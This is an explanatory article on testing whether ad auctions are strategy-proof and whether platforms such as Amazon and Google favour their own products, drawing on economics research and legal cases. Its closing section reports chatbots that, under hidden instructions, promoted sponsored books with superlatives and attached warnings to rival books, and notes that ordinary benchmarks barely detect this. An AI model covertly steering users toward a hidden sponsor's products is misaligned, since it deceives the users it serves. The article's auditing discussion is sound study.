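Suppose Ana bids for thousands of ad slots, each worth 10 to her. She picks a few bid levels, say 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and draws one at random for each auction. The draw must not depend on the page, the reader or the time of day, or she would be comparing different goods. For each level she works out how often she won and what she paid on average, counting a lost auction as a payment of zero.

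In a strategy-proof auction, the win rates determine the payments. If x(b) is the chance of winning with a bid of b, and a bid of zero costs nothing, the average payment is

p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(s) ds.

Roger Myerson proved this in 1981, and *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) bases its tests on his result. The second-price auction shows why it holds. When Ana raises her bid from s to slightly above s, she wins the few additional auctions in which the highest rival bid was about s, and she pays about s in each. Adding up these payments as her bid rises from 0 to b gives the formula.

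Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Then x(b) is b/10, its integral from 0 to 10 is 5, and a bid of 10 should cost 10 − 5 = 5 on average. Suppose the operator then secretly sets a floor at 80% of whatever Ana bids. Her win rates stay the same, because she still wins whenever her bid is the highest. But with a bid of 10, she pays 8 whenever the best rival bid is below 8 and 9 on average otherwise, so her average payment is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2.

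| Ana's bid | Win rate | Average payment, honest second-price | Average payment, hidden 80% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 80% | 3.20 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 5.00 | 8.20 |

Ana's win rates at her five bid levels are enough to check the payment. A higher bid never wins less often in a strategy-proof auction, so those win rates put the integral between 4 and 6. The payment for a bid of 10 should therefore also be between 4 and 6, and 8.2 is far outside that range.

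A first-price auction also fails this test, even if its operator is honest. Failure shows only that the auction isn't strategy-proof, which is a breach if the operator claimed it was.

The test can detect a price that reacts to Ana's bid, but it can't distinguish real competition from fake, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the operator announces that there is no reserve and then enters a fake bid of 8 in every auction. Bids below 8 never win, so the integral up to 10 shrinks to 1.8, and the formula gives 10 − 1.8 = 8.2. Ana pays exactly that. The auction passes because the fake bid doesn't depend on hers, even though she is overcharged by the same 3.2 as under the hidden floor. She may notice that bids below 8 always lose, but a real rival who always bid 8 would have the same effect.

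Ana should use only her own wins and bills in these calculations, because an operator like the one Foscari and colleagues study may lie to losers about the winning bid.

### How much honest bidding costs

The formula gives a yes or a no, and some departures matter more than others. Incentive-compatibility regret measures their size. It is the difference between what a bidder earns with its best possible bid and what it earns by bidding its true value v:

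regret(v) = max over b of E[u(b) − u(v)],

where u is the value of what the bidder wins minus what it pays, and E averages over the rivals' bids.

With the hidden 80% floor, Ana earns 10 − 8.2 = 1.8 per auction by bidding 10. Her best bid is about 6.1, which earns 3.05, so her regret is 1.25. If the floor were 50% of her bid, her regret would be 0.25. In a first-price auction it would be 2.5, since bidding 10 earns nothing and bidding 5 earns 2.5. With the fake bid of 8, her regret is zero because 10 is still her best bid. Regret therefore also fails to detect the fake bid, and it doesn't measure how much an operator has taken.

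To measure regret, a bidder has to find its best alternative bid, and trying every possible bid equally often wastes money. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) gives an algorithm for choosing which bids to try. In each round, the bidder enters a batch of auctions and splits them at random into equal blocks. It bids its true value in one block and a different alternative in each of the others. For every possible bid, the algorithm estimates the profit and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the bidder tries that bid more often. The next round uses the bids with the highest totals, so the bidder mostly tries bids that look profitable or that it has hardly tried before.

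With B possible bids, n auctions per round and T rounds, the error in the estimate shrinks at least as fast as

(B/T) × (ln T/n + √(ln T/n)),

leaving constants aside. The task is harder for a buying tool that wants to know the worst regret any of its clients could have, because it has to search over values as well as bids. Its error grows roughly with the square of B. It can save some auctions by using each bid twice, once as an alternative bid and once as some other client's true value.

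Feng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated search-ad auctions with five ad positions, in which each winner pays a price based on the next bid down. This format is known not to be strategy-proof. The test bidder had a value of 9.5 and a thousand possible bids, and faced 20 rivals whose bids were spread evenly between 0 and 10. With 1,024 auctions per round, eight blocks worked best. Using more blocks lets the algorithm try more bids, but each bid then gets so few auctions that a poor one can look good by luck. The algorithm did better than choosing bids at random, and better than a simple rule that experimented 10% of the time and otherwise used the bids that had done best so far. A bidder can also use the same algorithm to find profitable bids.

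*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) presents a later measure that doesn't require finding the best bid. It uses only small changes to existing bids and the resulting profits, which is convenient for an operator or auditor who can rerun old auctions from logs. A strategy-proof auction scores 1, a first-price auction scores 0, and the auction with the hidden 80% floor would score 0.36.

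### When last week's bids set this week's price

An exchange can base Ana's floor on her past bids instead of her current one. Within a single week, this floor looks the same as the fake bid of 8, so the auction passes the test. To detect it, she has to change her bids now and check whether her later prices change.

Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, found that several natural ways of doing this don't work, including adding a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose Ana bids 1 on 85% of page views and 10 on the rest, and the exchange picks the floor that would earn the most from her alone. A floor of 1 earns 1 per page view and a floor of 10 earns 1.50, so it picks 10. If she adds 1 to every bid, a floor of 2 earns 2 and a floor of 11 earns 1.65, so the floor drops to 2. She would conclude that the exchange rewards higher bids.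 Lahaie and colleagues show that raising her bids this way is certain not to lower the floor only if her bids have a monotone hazard rate, the condition that also kept the fines for sealed bids small. Multiplying every bid by 1.1 avoids the problem, because the best floor then rises by 10% too.

Raising a random half of Ana's bids and lowering the other half also doesn't work. If the exchange calculates one floor from all her bids on a news site, both halves face the same floor and the comparison shows nothing. She has to change all her bids on some sites and none on others, grouping the bids as the exchange does, and she may have to guess how it groups them. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, an earlier workshop version by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, adds that the test loses power when the exchange has other constraints on its floors. For example,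 if a publisher insists on a floor of at least 9, Ana can't see that it would otherwise have moved between 7 and 8.

Deng and Lahaie (2019), in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, combine tests for two conditions: each auction is strategy-proof on its own, and an honest bidder's expected profit today doesn't depend on its past bids. Both must hold for bidding one's true value to be the best strategy regardless of how much a bidder cares about the future.

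Testing the first condition takes only three bid levels. Ana's apparent profit, b·x(b) − p(b), is what she would earn if the slot were worth exactly her bid. Suppose a slot is worth 5 to her and she bids 4, 5 or 6, so that the lowest and highest bids are 20% below and above her value. In an honest second-price auction with the same rivals as before, her apparent profits are 0.80, 1.25 and 1.80. Dividing the two increases by 20% gives 2.25 and 2.75. To pass, the auction must put her value times her win rate between these figures, and it does, at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. With the hidden 80% floor, the upper figure is only 0.99, below 2.5, so the auction fails. Testing with these three bids would cost her less than 3% of her profit in an honest auction, while spreading bids evenly over the five levels in the table would cost about 24%.

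For the second condition, suppose each slot is worth 10, the best rival always bids 5, and this week's floor is 80% of last week's bid. Last week Ana bid 9 on some sites and 11 on others. This week she bids 10 everywhere and pays 7.20 on the first group and 8.80 on the second, so she can see that bidding higher last week made her worse off. She can use the same test to detect an exchange that stops inviting bidders with low past bids, but in that case her later profit rises with her earlier bids.

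In simulations using a week of one large advertiser's bids in more than 20 million auctions on Google's exchange, changing bids by 1% was enough to detect a price that had moved 40% of the way from the second-highest bid to the highest. Changes of 5% detected a price that had moved 20% of the way. The test for floors based on past bids needed larger changes. With changes of 20%, it detected these floors in every mixture of first- and second-price rules except a pure first-price auction, at a cost of 3% to 4% of that day's profit.

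The exception matters now that exchanges use first-price auctions. A bidder that bids its full value in one earns nothing with or without a floor, so its profit can't show whether a floor exists. Ana could instead bid 6 everywhere in the second week and compare how often she wins.

### What several records show together

Bidders who pool their records can check whether any of them placed the bid that set the price. The operator can still claim that a fake bid came from someone outside the group, but that explanation becomes less plausible when it is repeated over many auctions.

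Suppose ten equally strong bidders compete and seven of them pool their records. When one of the seven wins, the runner-up, whose bid sets the price, is equally likely to be any of the other nine, six of whom are in the pool. The pool should be able to trace the price to one of its own bids in about 67 of 100 wins. If the operator uses a fake bid to set the price in a fifth of the auctions, that number falls to about 53, and 100 wins will usually be enough to notice the difference. The three outsiders might also lower the number by bidding more than the others, but then they should win more often too, so it is suspicious if they keep coming second and hardly ever win.

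*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) makes this contrast precise for a different offence, collusion among bidders. In its model, colluders coordinate through shared random signals so that each one's history looks exactly like an honest competitor's. Any test of a single history therefore flags colluders no more often than it flags honest bidders, while a test that compares two histories from the same data detects collusion almost every time. But if the shared signal carries over from one round to the next instead of being redrawn, a single history begins to show a pattern.

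If Ana's test shows that she pays 8.2 instead of 5, she still doesn't know who gets the difference. Bidders and publishers can find out by combining their records. With a 20% fee, the publisher should receive 6.56 if the exchange passes the higher price on, and only 4 if the exchange or buying tool keeps the difference. Comparing records sale by sale is technically possible because OpenRTB, the industry's common message format, carries an identifier for each auction and the final price.

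Contracts with an exchange may require bidders to keep prices and auction data confidential. Sharing bids with rivals can also raise concerns under competition law, since the same records would help a cartel check that its members were keeping to their agreement. The risk is smaller if bidders give old records to an independent auditor who reports only how many prices the group can't account for. The multi-party computation described earlier could produce the same number without showing anybody the bids. A company that runs a buying tool already holds many advertisers' bids and could make the comparison itself, but it has little reason to do so if it also operates the auction.

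### Replaying an auction with every bid under control

An auditor with a working copy of the mechanism can rerun an auction with the same rivals and a different bid, which a bidder can never do. Milionis and Pires calculate how many runs the auditor needs to test whether the mechanism is strategy-proof. They call a mechanism ε-far from strategy-proof if making it strategy-proof would require changing its outcomes for at least a share ε of all bid combinations.

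The basic test picks a bidder at random, holds everyone else's bids fixed, and compares two bids by that bidder. If the higher bid gets less of the item, the mechanism fails. With n bidders, about n/ε runs are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and no test can do much better. Checking the prices too takes about as many runs, but the calculation can be extremely slow. A faster method needs more runs.

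If 20 bidders can each bid either high or low, there are about a million combinations. An auditor needs a few thousand runs to find out whether 1% of them are wrong, but something like a million to be sure of finding a single bad one. This kind of test is therefore very unlikely to catch an operator that cheats only under one rare combination. It also measures the share of combinations that are wrong, not the money involved, so an enormous overcharge counts the same as a trivial one. But the test requires no assumption about why the operator might cheat, which is an advantage when the operator is a program with an unknown objective.

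### How an operator can get past the tests

The number of auctions needed to detect cheating rises steeply as cheating becomes rarer. If the operator applies the 80% floor to one auction in 20, Ana's average payment for a bid of 10 rises from 5 to 5.16. Prices in an honest auction vary so much that she would need roughly 2,600 wins at that bid to have a four-in-five chance of noticing, even if she knew the honest average exactly. Halving the rate of cheating would quadruple that number. A large advertiser can win that many auctions in an hour, but a small shop may never win enough.

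Changes in demand can distort any test that compares different periods. The basic test avoids this by drawing a bid at random for each auction, so every bid level faces the same mix of rivals. The algorithm of Feng and colleagues is more vulnerable to these changes, because it tries different bids in different rounds and its guarantees assume that the market stays the same. A bid it tried mostly in a quiet November may look better than one it tried mostly in a busy December. Feng and colleagues leave changing markets and trials on real auctions to later work.

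An operator may also recognize a test. Suppose Ana almost always bids 10 and occasionally tries 2, 4, 6 or 8. If the operator treats the unusual bids honestly and cheats only at 10, she will catch it, because the win rates at the low bids imply a payment of 5. But the operator can make a payment of 8.2 look right by rejecting everything she bids below 8, and since those bids are rare, it gives up almost nothing. Ana can best protect herself by making small changes to her bids all the time instead of running a large experiment once a year, so that her test bids look like her ordinary ones. An operator that can't tell which bids are tests has to treat all of them honestly or risk discovery.

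### When the platform places the bids

All these tests assume that Ana chooses her own bids. With auto-bidding, she gives the platform a budget or a target, such as an average cost of 10 per sale, and its software decides what to bid on each page view. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, point out that only the platform has the data and computing power to bid well in such markets. The platform predicts what each page view is worth to her, uses its own software to bid for her against other advertisers, and writes the auction rules.

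Ana can still vary the budget or target she reports, but the results are hard to interpret. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example in which four page views are sold in honest second-price auctions, with a budget of 20 for Ana and 49 for Ben.

| Worth to | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
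| Ben | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both report their true budgets, the market can settle with Ana's software bidding 70% of her values and Ben's bidding 91% of his. Ana gets pages 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to her, for 19.11. If she reports a budget of only 10, her software ends up bidding her full values. Pages 3 and 4 would then cost Ben 50, which he can't afford, so his software cuts its bids to about 22% of his values and wins only page 4. Ana gets the other three pages, worth 72.1 to her, for 10.

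An advertiser who bids through software in a second-price auction can do better by understating her budget, even when nobody has cheated. If she were bidding for herself, a gain from misreporting would be evidence that the operator had broken the rules, but with auto-bidders it may only reflect how the other advertisers' software responded. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price auctions have the same problem if the software is free to bid as it likes. The problem disappears in their model if the software must bid the same percentage of the advertiser's value in every first-price auction, though advertisers might then gain by splitting a campaign into several.

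An auditor may not be able to calculate what honest auctions would have produced and compare that with what happened. Li and Tang prove that, when advertisers in second-price auctions set a target return, even approximating a stable outcome is computationally hard in general. There can also be several stable outcomes that differ widely, so an unfavourable result doesn't show that the platform interfered.

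An advertiser who can't test an auction can still bid in a way that gives the operator less to gain from cheating. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, consider an operator that may change its rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising a reserve price. They show that an advertiser who suspects this earns more by setting a target average cost per sale than by stating the most it would pay for one more sale, and that the operator can then credibly keep to its announced rules. When the target is binding, Ana's software always spends exactly its target, say 10 per sale. If the operator raises the prices she pays, she buys fewer page views and makes fewer sales, so the operator collects less.

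This protection depends on the operator's software. If the platform overstates how many sales an ad will bring, its software can bid too much for Ana even when the auction follows every rule. She can count the sales on her own website, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be. Where the platform allows outside bidding tools, she could also split her page views at random between the platform's software and an independent program. But Li and Tang found that such comparisons are widely biased in second-price markets, because auto-bidders adjust to their results across all auctions, and a change in one half of the experiment alters prices in the other.

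## Measuring whether a platform favours its own products

A bidder who varies her bids can compare what she paid with what she should have paid under the announced rule. A court can make the same comparison using the bids and bills. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over its auctions for sponsored listings, which Amazon had described as second-price. According to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* (2026), they allege that Amazon charged winners their own bids close to 80% of the time. Amazon says the same pricing system saved advertisers more than $8 billion.

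Nobody can run that check on Amazon's ordinary search results, because Amazon doesn't publish the weights behind them. A battery seller who ranks below Amazon's own brand therefore can't name a rule that Amazon broke. The seller can only complain of self-preferencing, which means that a platform treats its own products better than the rival products it carries. A higher ranking alone doesn't show this, because Amazon's batteries may deserve it.

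### Why a published formula wouldn't settle the matter

Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, describe a simple ranking rule that gives each offer the score

v − α × p,

where v is the platform's estimate of what the offer is worth to the user, p is its price, and α is the weight on price. Suppose Amazon's own pack of batteries is worth 12 to Ana and costs 8, while Ben's pack is worth 10 and costs 5. If α is 1, the rule ranks by what Ana gains, and Ben's pack comes first by 5 to 4. If α is 0, price doesn't count and Amazon's pack comes first by 12 to 10. The order switches at α = 2/3.

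Ignoring the price (α = 0) can be justified. If both packs cost the same to make, it gives the ranking that maximizes the combined gains of buyers and sellers, because the price only moves money from one to the other. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) therefore call a ranking biased only if no weighting of buyers' and sellers' gains would justify it. By that definition, neither order of the two packs is biased, but putting Amazon's pack first would be biased if the pack were worth only 9 and also cost 5.

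A platform may also have aims that such a weighting leaves out. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses the advice an independent adviser would give as its benchmark. It lists fifteen other objectives that can make a ranking differ from that advice, including earning commission, selling advertising space, learning users' preferences, keeping users on the site and protecting the site from fraud. Sellers see only their place on the page, so they can't tell which objective produced it.

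A platform doesn't always benefit from favouring its own products. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Jeon and Drugov, 2026) models a streaming service that pays a fixed fee for outside content. Promoting its own shows strengthens its position in the next fee negotiation, but promoting whatever viewers expect to be better makes the service more attractive. The service favours its own shows or outside ones depending on which motive is stronger.

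Researchers and courts have several ways to investigate, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare own and rival products with similar price, rating and delivery | Do the platform's products rank higher than their visible features predict? | Search results |
| Compare sales at the same position | Do the platform's products make as good use of a place as others? | Sales figures |
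| Track results while a law or rule changes | Did the platform change how it treats its own products? | Search results from before and after |
| Change what users see | Do users gain or lose from the ranking? | Volunteers or the platform's cooperation |
| Read code and internal documents | What did the firm intend, and what did it know? | Legal powers |

### Comparing products that look alike

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had 184 frequent Amazon customers in the US install a browser extension in 2022. It captured the 228,281 results they saw across 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Some of this advantage reflected the products' merits. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for the others, and had more than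 twice as many reviews.

The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a product's position. After they allowed for price, reviews, delivery, stock and how closely the title matched the search, Amazon's brands still ranked 3.8 places higher. Paying for a sponsored listing raised a product by about 6.6 places. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no measurable advantage, so brand familiarity is unlikely to explain the gap.

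But the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe everything Amazon knows about its products. If shoppers click on and buy Amazon's batteries more often than the reviews suggest, those 3.8 places may be deserved.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no self-preferencing in more than a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. They measured a product's visibility across the whole site rather than its position in one search. Their first study controlled for hidden differences in quality by following identical products. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon features one of them in the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase buttons. The featured seller changes over time, so the researchers could compare the same item's visibility when Amazon was featured and when another firm was.

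Only one of eight samples showed a significant difference, with French best-sellers 4.9% more visible when Amazon was the featured seller. Even if Amazon never favoured itself, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The study doesn't test whether Amazon features itself too often, and the choice of featured seller matters a great deal to sellers. Nearly 98% of Amazon purchases are made through the Buy Box, according to the FTC's complaint as reported in GeekWire's *FTC vs. Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos' alleged role*.

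The second study compared products from Amazon Basics, Amazon's best-known house brand, with close substitutes that other sellers offered under their own brands. The Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than the substitutes.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the American result. Fewer than a fifth of the searches that Farronato and colleagues recorded returned any Amazon brand. A product can rank high whenever it appears and still have little visibility across the site because it appears in few searches. The two teams also worked in different countries, and Jürgensmeier and Skiera used anonymous searches, so they couldn't detect favouritism in personalized results.

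The result also depends on which features researchers adjust for. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for sales rank, among other things. If Amazon had unfairly moved its batteries up the page a year ago, they would have sold more since then, and adjusting for sales would treat those extra sales as merit. Adjusting for Amazon's Prime delivery badge raises the same problem, because sellers usually get the badge by paying Amazon to store and ship their goods. But if researchers leave these features out, they may mistake ranking popular, quickly delivered products first for favouritism. A careful study would report results with and without these adjustments.

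### Tracking the results while the law changed

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, looked for sudden changes in the ranking of Amazon's own products, which avoids having to decide what rank they deserve. Their appeal to shoppers probably changes slowly, so a sudden change in ranking probably means that Amazon has changed how it treats them.

The EU's Digital Markets Act prompted Waldfogel's study of Amazon. The Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from others. The European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper on 6 September 2023 and gave it six months to comply. Waldfogel was already running 100 common searches every week on 22 Amazon sites around the world, and by March 2024 he had 8.2 million usable listings.

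Until the end of October 2023, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than their price, ratings and other basic features predicted. The advantage then dropped abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there, while the advantages of other common brands, such as Logitech and Philips, hardly changed. These figures are much larger than the 3.8 places in the American study, partly because Waldfogel adjusted for fewer features and collected longer lists of results.

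In March 2024 Amazon told the Commission that its ranking models did not distinguish between its own products and those of other sellers. The previous summer, the ranking had placed Amazon's brands ten places higher. If Amazon's statement was true, it is hard to see how that earlier ranking could also have been neutral.

Another possible explanation is that Amazon simply stopped selling some of its brands that autumn, which might have produced similar figures. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, it fell by only about two places. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared at all, and Amazon's share of the listings fell by about a third.

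It is also unclear which law Amazon was responding to. The change was about as large outside the EU as inside it, and the FTC had sued Amazon in the same month as its designation under the Digital Markets Act. This matters for judging the Act, but not for detecting a change in treatment. A more serious limit is that the method can't show whether the remaining 20 places were deserved.

### Letting shoppers judge

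Another test compares how often shoppers buy products shown in the same place. Suppose 5% of shoppers who see an outside product in third place buy it, but only 4% buy an Amazon product there. Amazon seems to be giving its own products places where outside products would sell better. Researchers don't need to list every feature that makes a product attractive, because shoppers have already weighed those features.

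Jürgensmeier and Skiera describe an earlier study that applied this idea to songs on Spotify's playlists. The idea is harder to apply to shops because they rarely release sales figures. It can also mislead when products in the same position qualify for it by different margins. If Amazon's products narrowly qualify for first place and outside products qualify by a wide margin, Amazon's will sell less there even under a fair ranking.

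None of these tests shows whether shoppers are worse off. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) studied that question in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, using a browser extension that changed which products people saw on Amazon. In their 2023 experiment, the extension hid Amazon's brands from one random group of American shoppers, hid randomly chosen products from a second group, and changed nothing for a third. The participants completed set shopping tasks, and the extension then tracked their browsing for eight weeks.

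Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, though with fewer reviews. They didn't search longer or visit other shops more. The researchers used these choices to model what shoppers value. The model implies that removing Amazon's brands would reduce the benefit shoppers get from buying in the studied categories by 5.4%, or about 17 cents per search. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices.

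They also used the model to simulate moving Amazon's brands down to the positions that their visible features would justify. A ban on self-preferencing seems to require this change, yet the change left shoppers slightly worse off. Some shoppers like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

The experiment covers only the short run, and only frequent Amazon customers who shop on a computer. In the model, other sellers can change their prices but cannot improve their products, enter the market or leave it. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the team had completed the research and analysis.

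### When favouring your own product does harm

Economists who see little wrong with self-preferencing point out that supermarkets have always given their own brands good shelf space. Farronato and colleagues cite an estimate that store brands make up almost 20% of products sold in physical shops, whereas Amazon's own brands made up 2.5% of past orders by participants in their study. Store brands add choice and put downward pressure on other brands' prices. A platform that hides better products also risks losing customers.

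Amazon seems to run little risk of losing customers by favouring its own products. In a survey by Jürgensmeier and Skiera, most shoppers already believed that Amazon did this, and most said that proof of it wouldn't change how they shopped. A platform that nearly everyone uses may not lose trade by pushing a poor product, as a small shop soon would.

Franck and Peitz distinguish two kinds of harm, foreclosure and exploitation. Foreclosure means weakening competitors by keeping customers from them. These competitors may be other products on the platform or other ways to reach customers, such as a seller's own website. Exploitation means using control of the page to take more from users or sellers, for instance by making unpaid results so weak that sellers have to buy advertisements. A platform can do either without owning any of the products. It can also favour its own products without causing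 either harm. Jürgensmeier and Skiera mention a study of hotel-booking sites that gave worse positions to hotels offering lower prices elsewhere. This discouraged hotels from selling more cheaply through other channels, even though the sites weren't promoting hotels of their own.

Franck and Peitz would have a court decide whether a ranking did harm by asking how visible each offer was, how much that affected choices, which other ranking to compare the platform's ranking with, why the platform treated offers differently, and whether this caused the alleged harm. The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose Amazon's pack is again worth 12 to Ana and costs 8, while Ben's is worth 10 to her and now costs 7. She gains 4 from Amazon's pack and 3 from Ben's, so putting Ben's first makes her worse off if she buys whatever comes first and nothing else changes.

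But Ben may charge 7 only because a lower price wouldn't have moved him up the page. Under a ranking based on what buyers gain, he could cut his price to 5 and take first place, and Ana would gain 5. A court that assumed prices would stay the same would conclude that the favouritism helped her, while one that accounted for Ben's price cut would conclude that it hurt her. Shoppers could also lose from a company's response to such a ranking, for example if Amazon dropped its house brands because it could no longer promote them.

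The experiment's finding about demotion is therefore good evidence of how shopping would change over the next month, but weak evidence of what would happen over ten years. To judge the long-term effects, a court would want to know whether rivals lost enough sales to cut investment or leave the market, and whether prices then rose or quality fell. That evidence may not exist until it is too late to bring the rivals back.

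### Two legal standards of proof in Europe

The Google Shopping case shows how long it can take to prove harm. The European Commission opened its investigation of Google's search results in November 2010, after complaints from price-comparison sites. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own comparison service prominently while its general ranking algorithms pushed rival services down. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

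*Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the test that commentators have drawn from the Court of Justice's judgment in the Google case. The test requires substantial market power, promotion of the firm's own service combined with demotion of rivals, evidence that this significantly shut rivals out, and particular circumstances that made the harm worse. The Court did not require dominant firms to treat everyone equally. The Commission doesn't have to show that Google would have driven out an equally efficient competitor, and convincing circumstantial evidence can be enough.

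The Digital Markets Act removes the need to prove harm. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million under the act for favouring its own services in search, 28 months after opening the investigation. It fined Google another €430 million over its app store. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) lists shopping, hotels, transport and sports results among the services that Google favoured.

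PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains the reasoning in the full decision. The Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from search on the results page, whether others offered similar services there, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. Prominence includes how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures or a special box, and what users can do with it. For example, Google's product results had their own tab at the top of the page, and no individual rival had one.

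Anyone with a browser can check most of this. No ordinary link could get the box, the filters or the tab, so the Commission didn't have to estimate how high each link should rank. The 20-place advantage that remained in Waldfogel's study would be much harder to judge under the same law, because Amazon's products and its rivals' compete in one list.

Google argued that a search engine may answer in any format, and that a rival service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative. The Commission replied that similarity depends on which tasks a service performs. It also found that rivals don't get equal treatment if they have to become Google's business partners to appear in its special boxes, because that makes them suppliers to Google's own service.

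A standard that applies regardless of harm can forbid features that users like. One of the nine services in the decision is a box that lets people play games such as solitaire on the results page. Google writes the games itself, and the box saves players a click. The act makes this trade-off so that a regulator can enforce the rule within a few years.

The decision gave Google 60 days, until about 21 September 2026, to either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the extra prominence from its own. When the decision came, Google had begun testing changes, which the European Commission called substantial progress, but the measures in force had not changed since March 2024. The Commission was still discussing how the same principles apply to Google's AI-written answers. The fine was about 0.13% of Google's annual turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 10%. Xinhua's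 *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of continued non-compliance.

### What the Amazon case needs from inside the company

The FTC's antitrust case against Amazon, filed in September 2023 and joined by 18 states and Puerto Rico, has yet to reach trial. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's last major pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from 29 March 2027, but that date may slip. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that after a California judge called the January start of a related trial unrealistic, Amazon and the FTC argued over whether to keep the March date.

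Much of the case concerns prices rather than Amazon's own brands. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere, and that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. A seller with many products could test for this practice by cutting the prices of a random half on its own website and checking whether those products lose the Buy Box more often than the rest.

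The FTC also accuses Amazon of ranking its own products above ones it knows are better. In the complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Amazon Manipulates Its Algorithms to Stay Ahead of Third-Party Private Label Competitors*, the FTC points in particular to recommendation boxes that push ordinary results down the page. A study of only unpaid search positions, like Jürgensmeier and Skiera's, would miss these boxes. No outside study can show what Amazon knew. The FTC needs internal tests, messages and testimony to show that, and firms don't always keep such records. GeekWire reports an allegation that Amazon destroyed more than two years of communications after the FTC had told it to preserve them.

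The code may reveal less than the messages. Amazon says its models don't distinguish its own products, but that could be literally true of a model that favours them. Suppose Amazon trains a model to maximize profit and hides the brand from it. If Amazon's products tend to have fast delivery, a certain style of title and a high margin, the model can learn to favour products with that title style and delivery speed, without any code that mentions Amazon.

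An auditor with access to the model could rerun searches with the brand and seller swapped between two otherwise identical listings. If the listings changed position, the model would be using brand or seller to rank them. If they didn't, the auditor could vary delivery speed, title and sales history one at a time to see which raises Amazon's products in the results. Someone would still have to decide whether each of those factors measures what shoppers want or merely which products are Amazon's.

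## Checking AI agents that recommend, sell or run a marketplace

An auditor needs Amazon's cooperation to swap the brands on two of its listings, but anyone can run the same test on an AI assistant by pasting two offers into a request and then swapping their brands. The test is also more useful there, because an assistant may give one recommendation where a shop would show a page of results. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts six large companies that have released personal agents since mid-2026 and warns that such agents may favour partners and advertisers.

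### How an agent comes to serve someone else

The simplest way to give an assistant a hidden aim is to tell it what to sell, in instructions that the user doesn't see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language for them 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They also attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often. Outright false claims were rare. A shopper who reads one answer may take it for honest enthusiasm, though the pattern is obvious across many answers. Ordinary quality tests are likely to miss it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling models to serve ads lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

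With paid placement, the operator sells a place among the offers the model sees, without changing the model's instructions. In the book experiment, chatbots that had sponsored titles to place but no instruction to persuade described sponsored and other books in almost identical terms. To detect that kind of sponsorship, a checker would have to compare which offers appear and which are missing, because reading the answer wouldn't reveal it. Someone other than the operator may also have sold the place. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that serve ads to the agents that connect to them.

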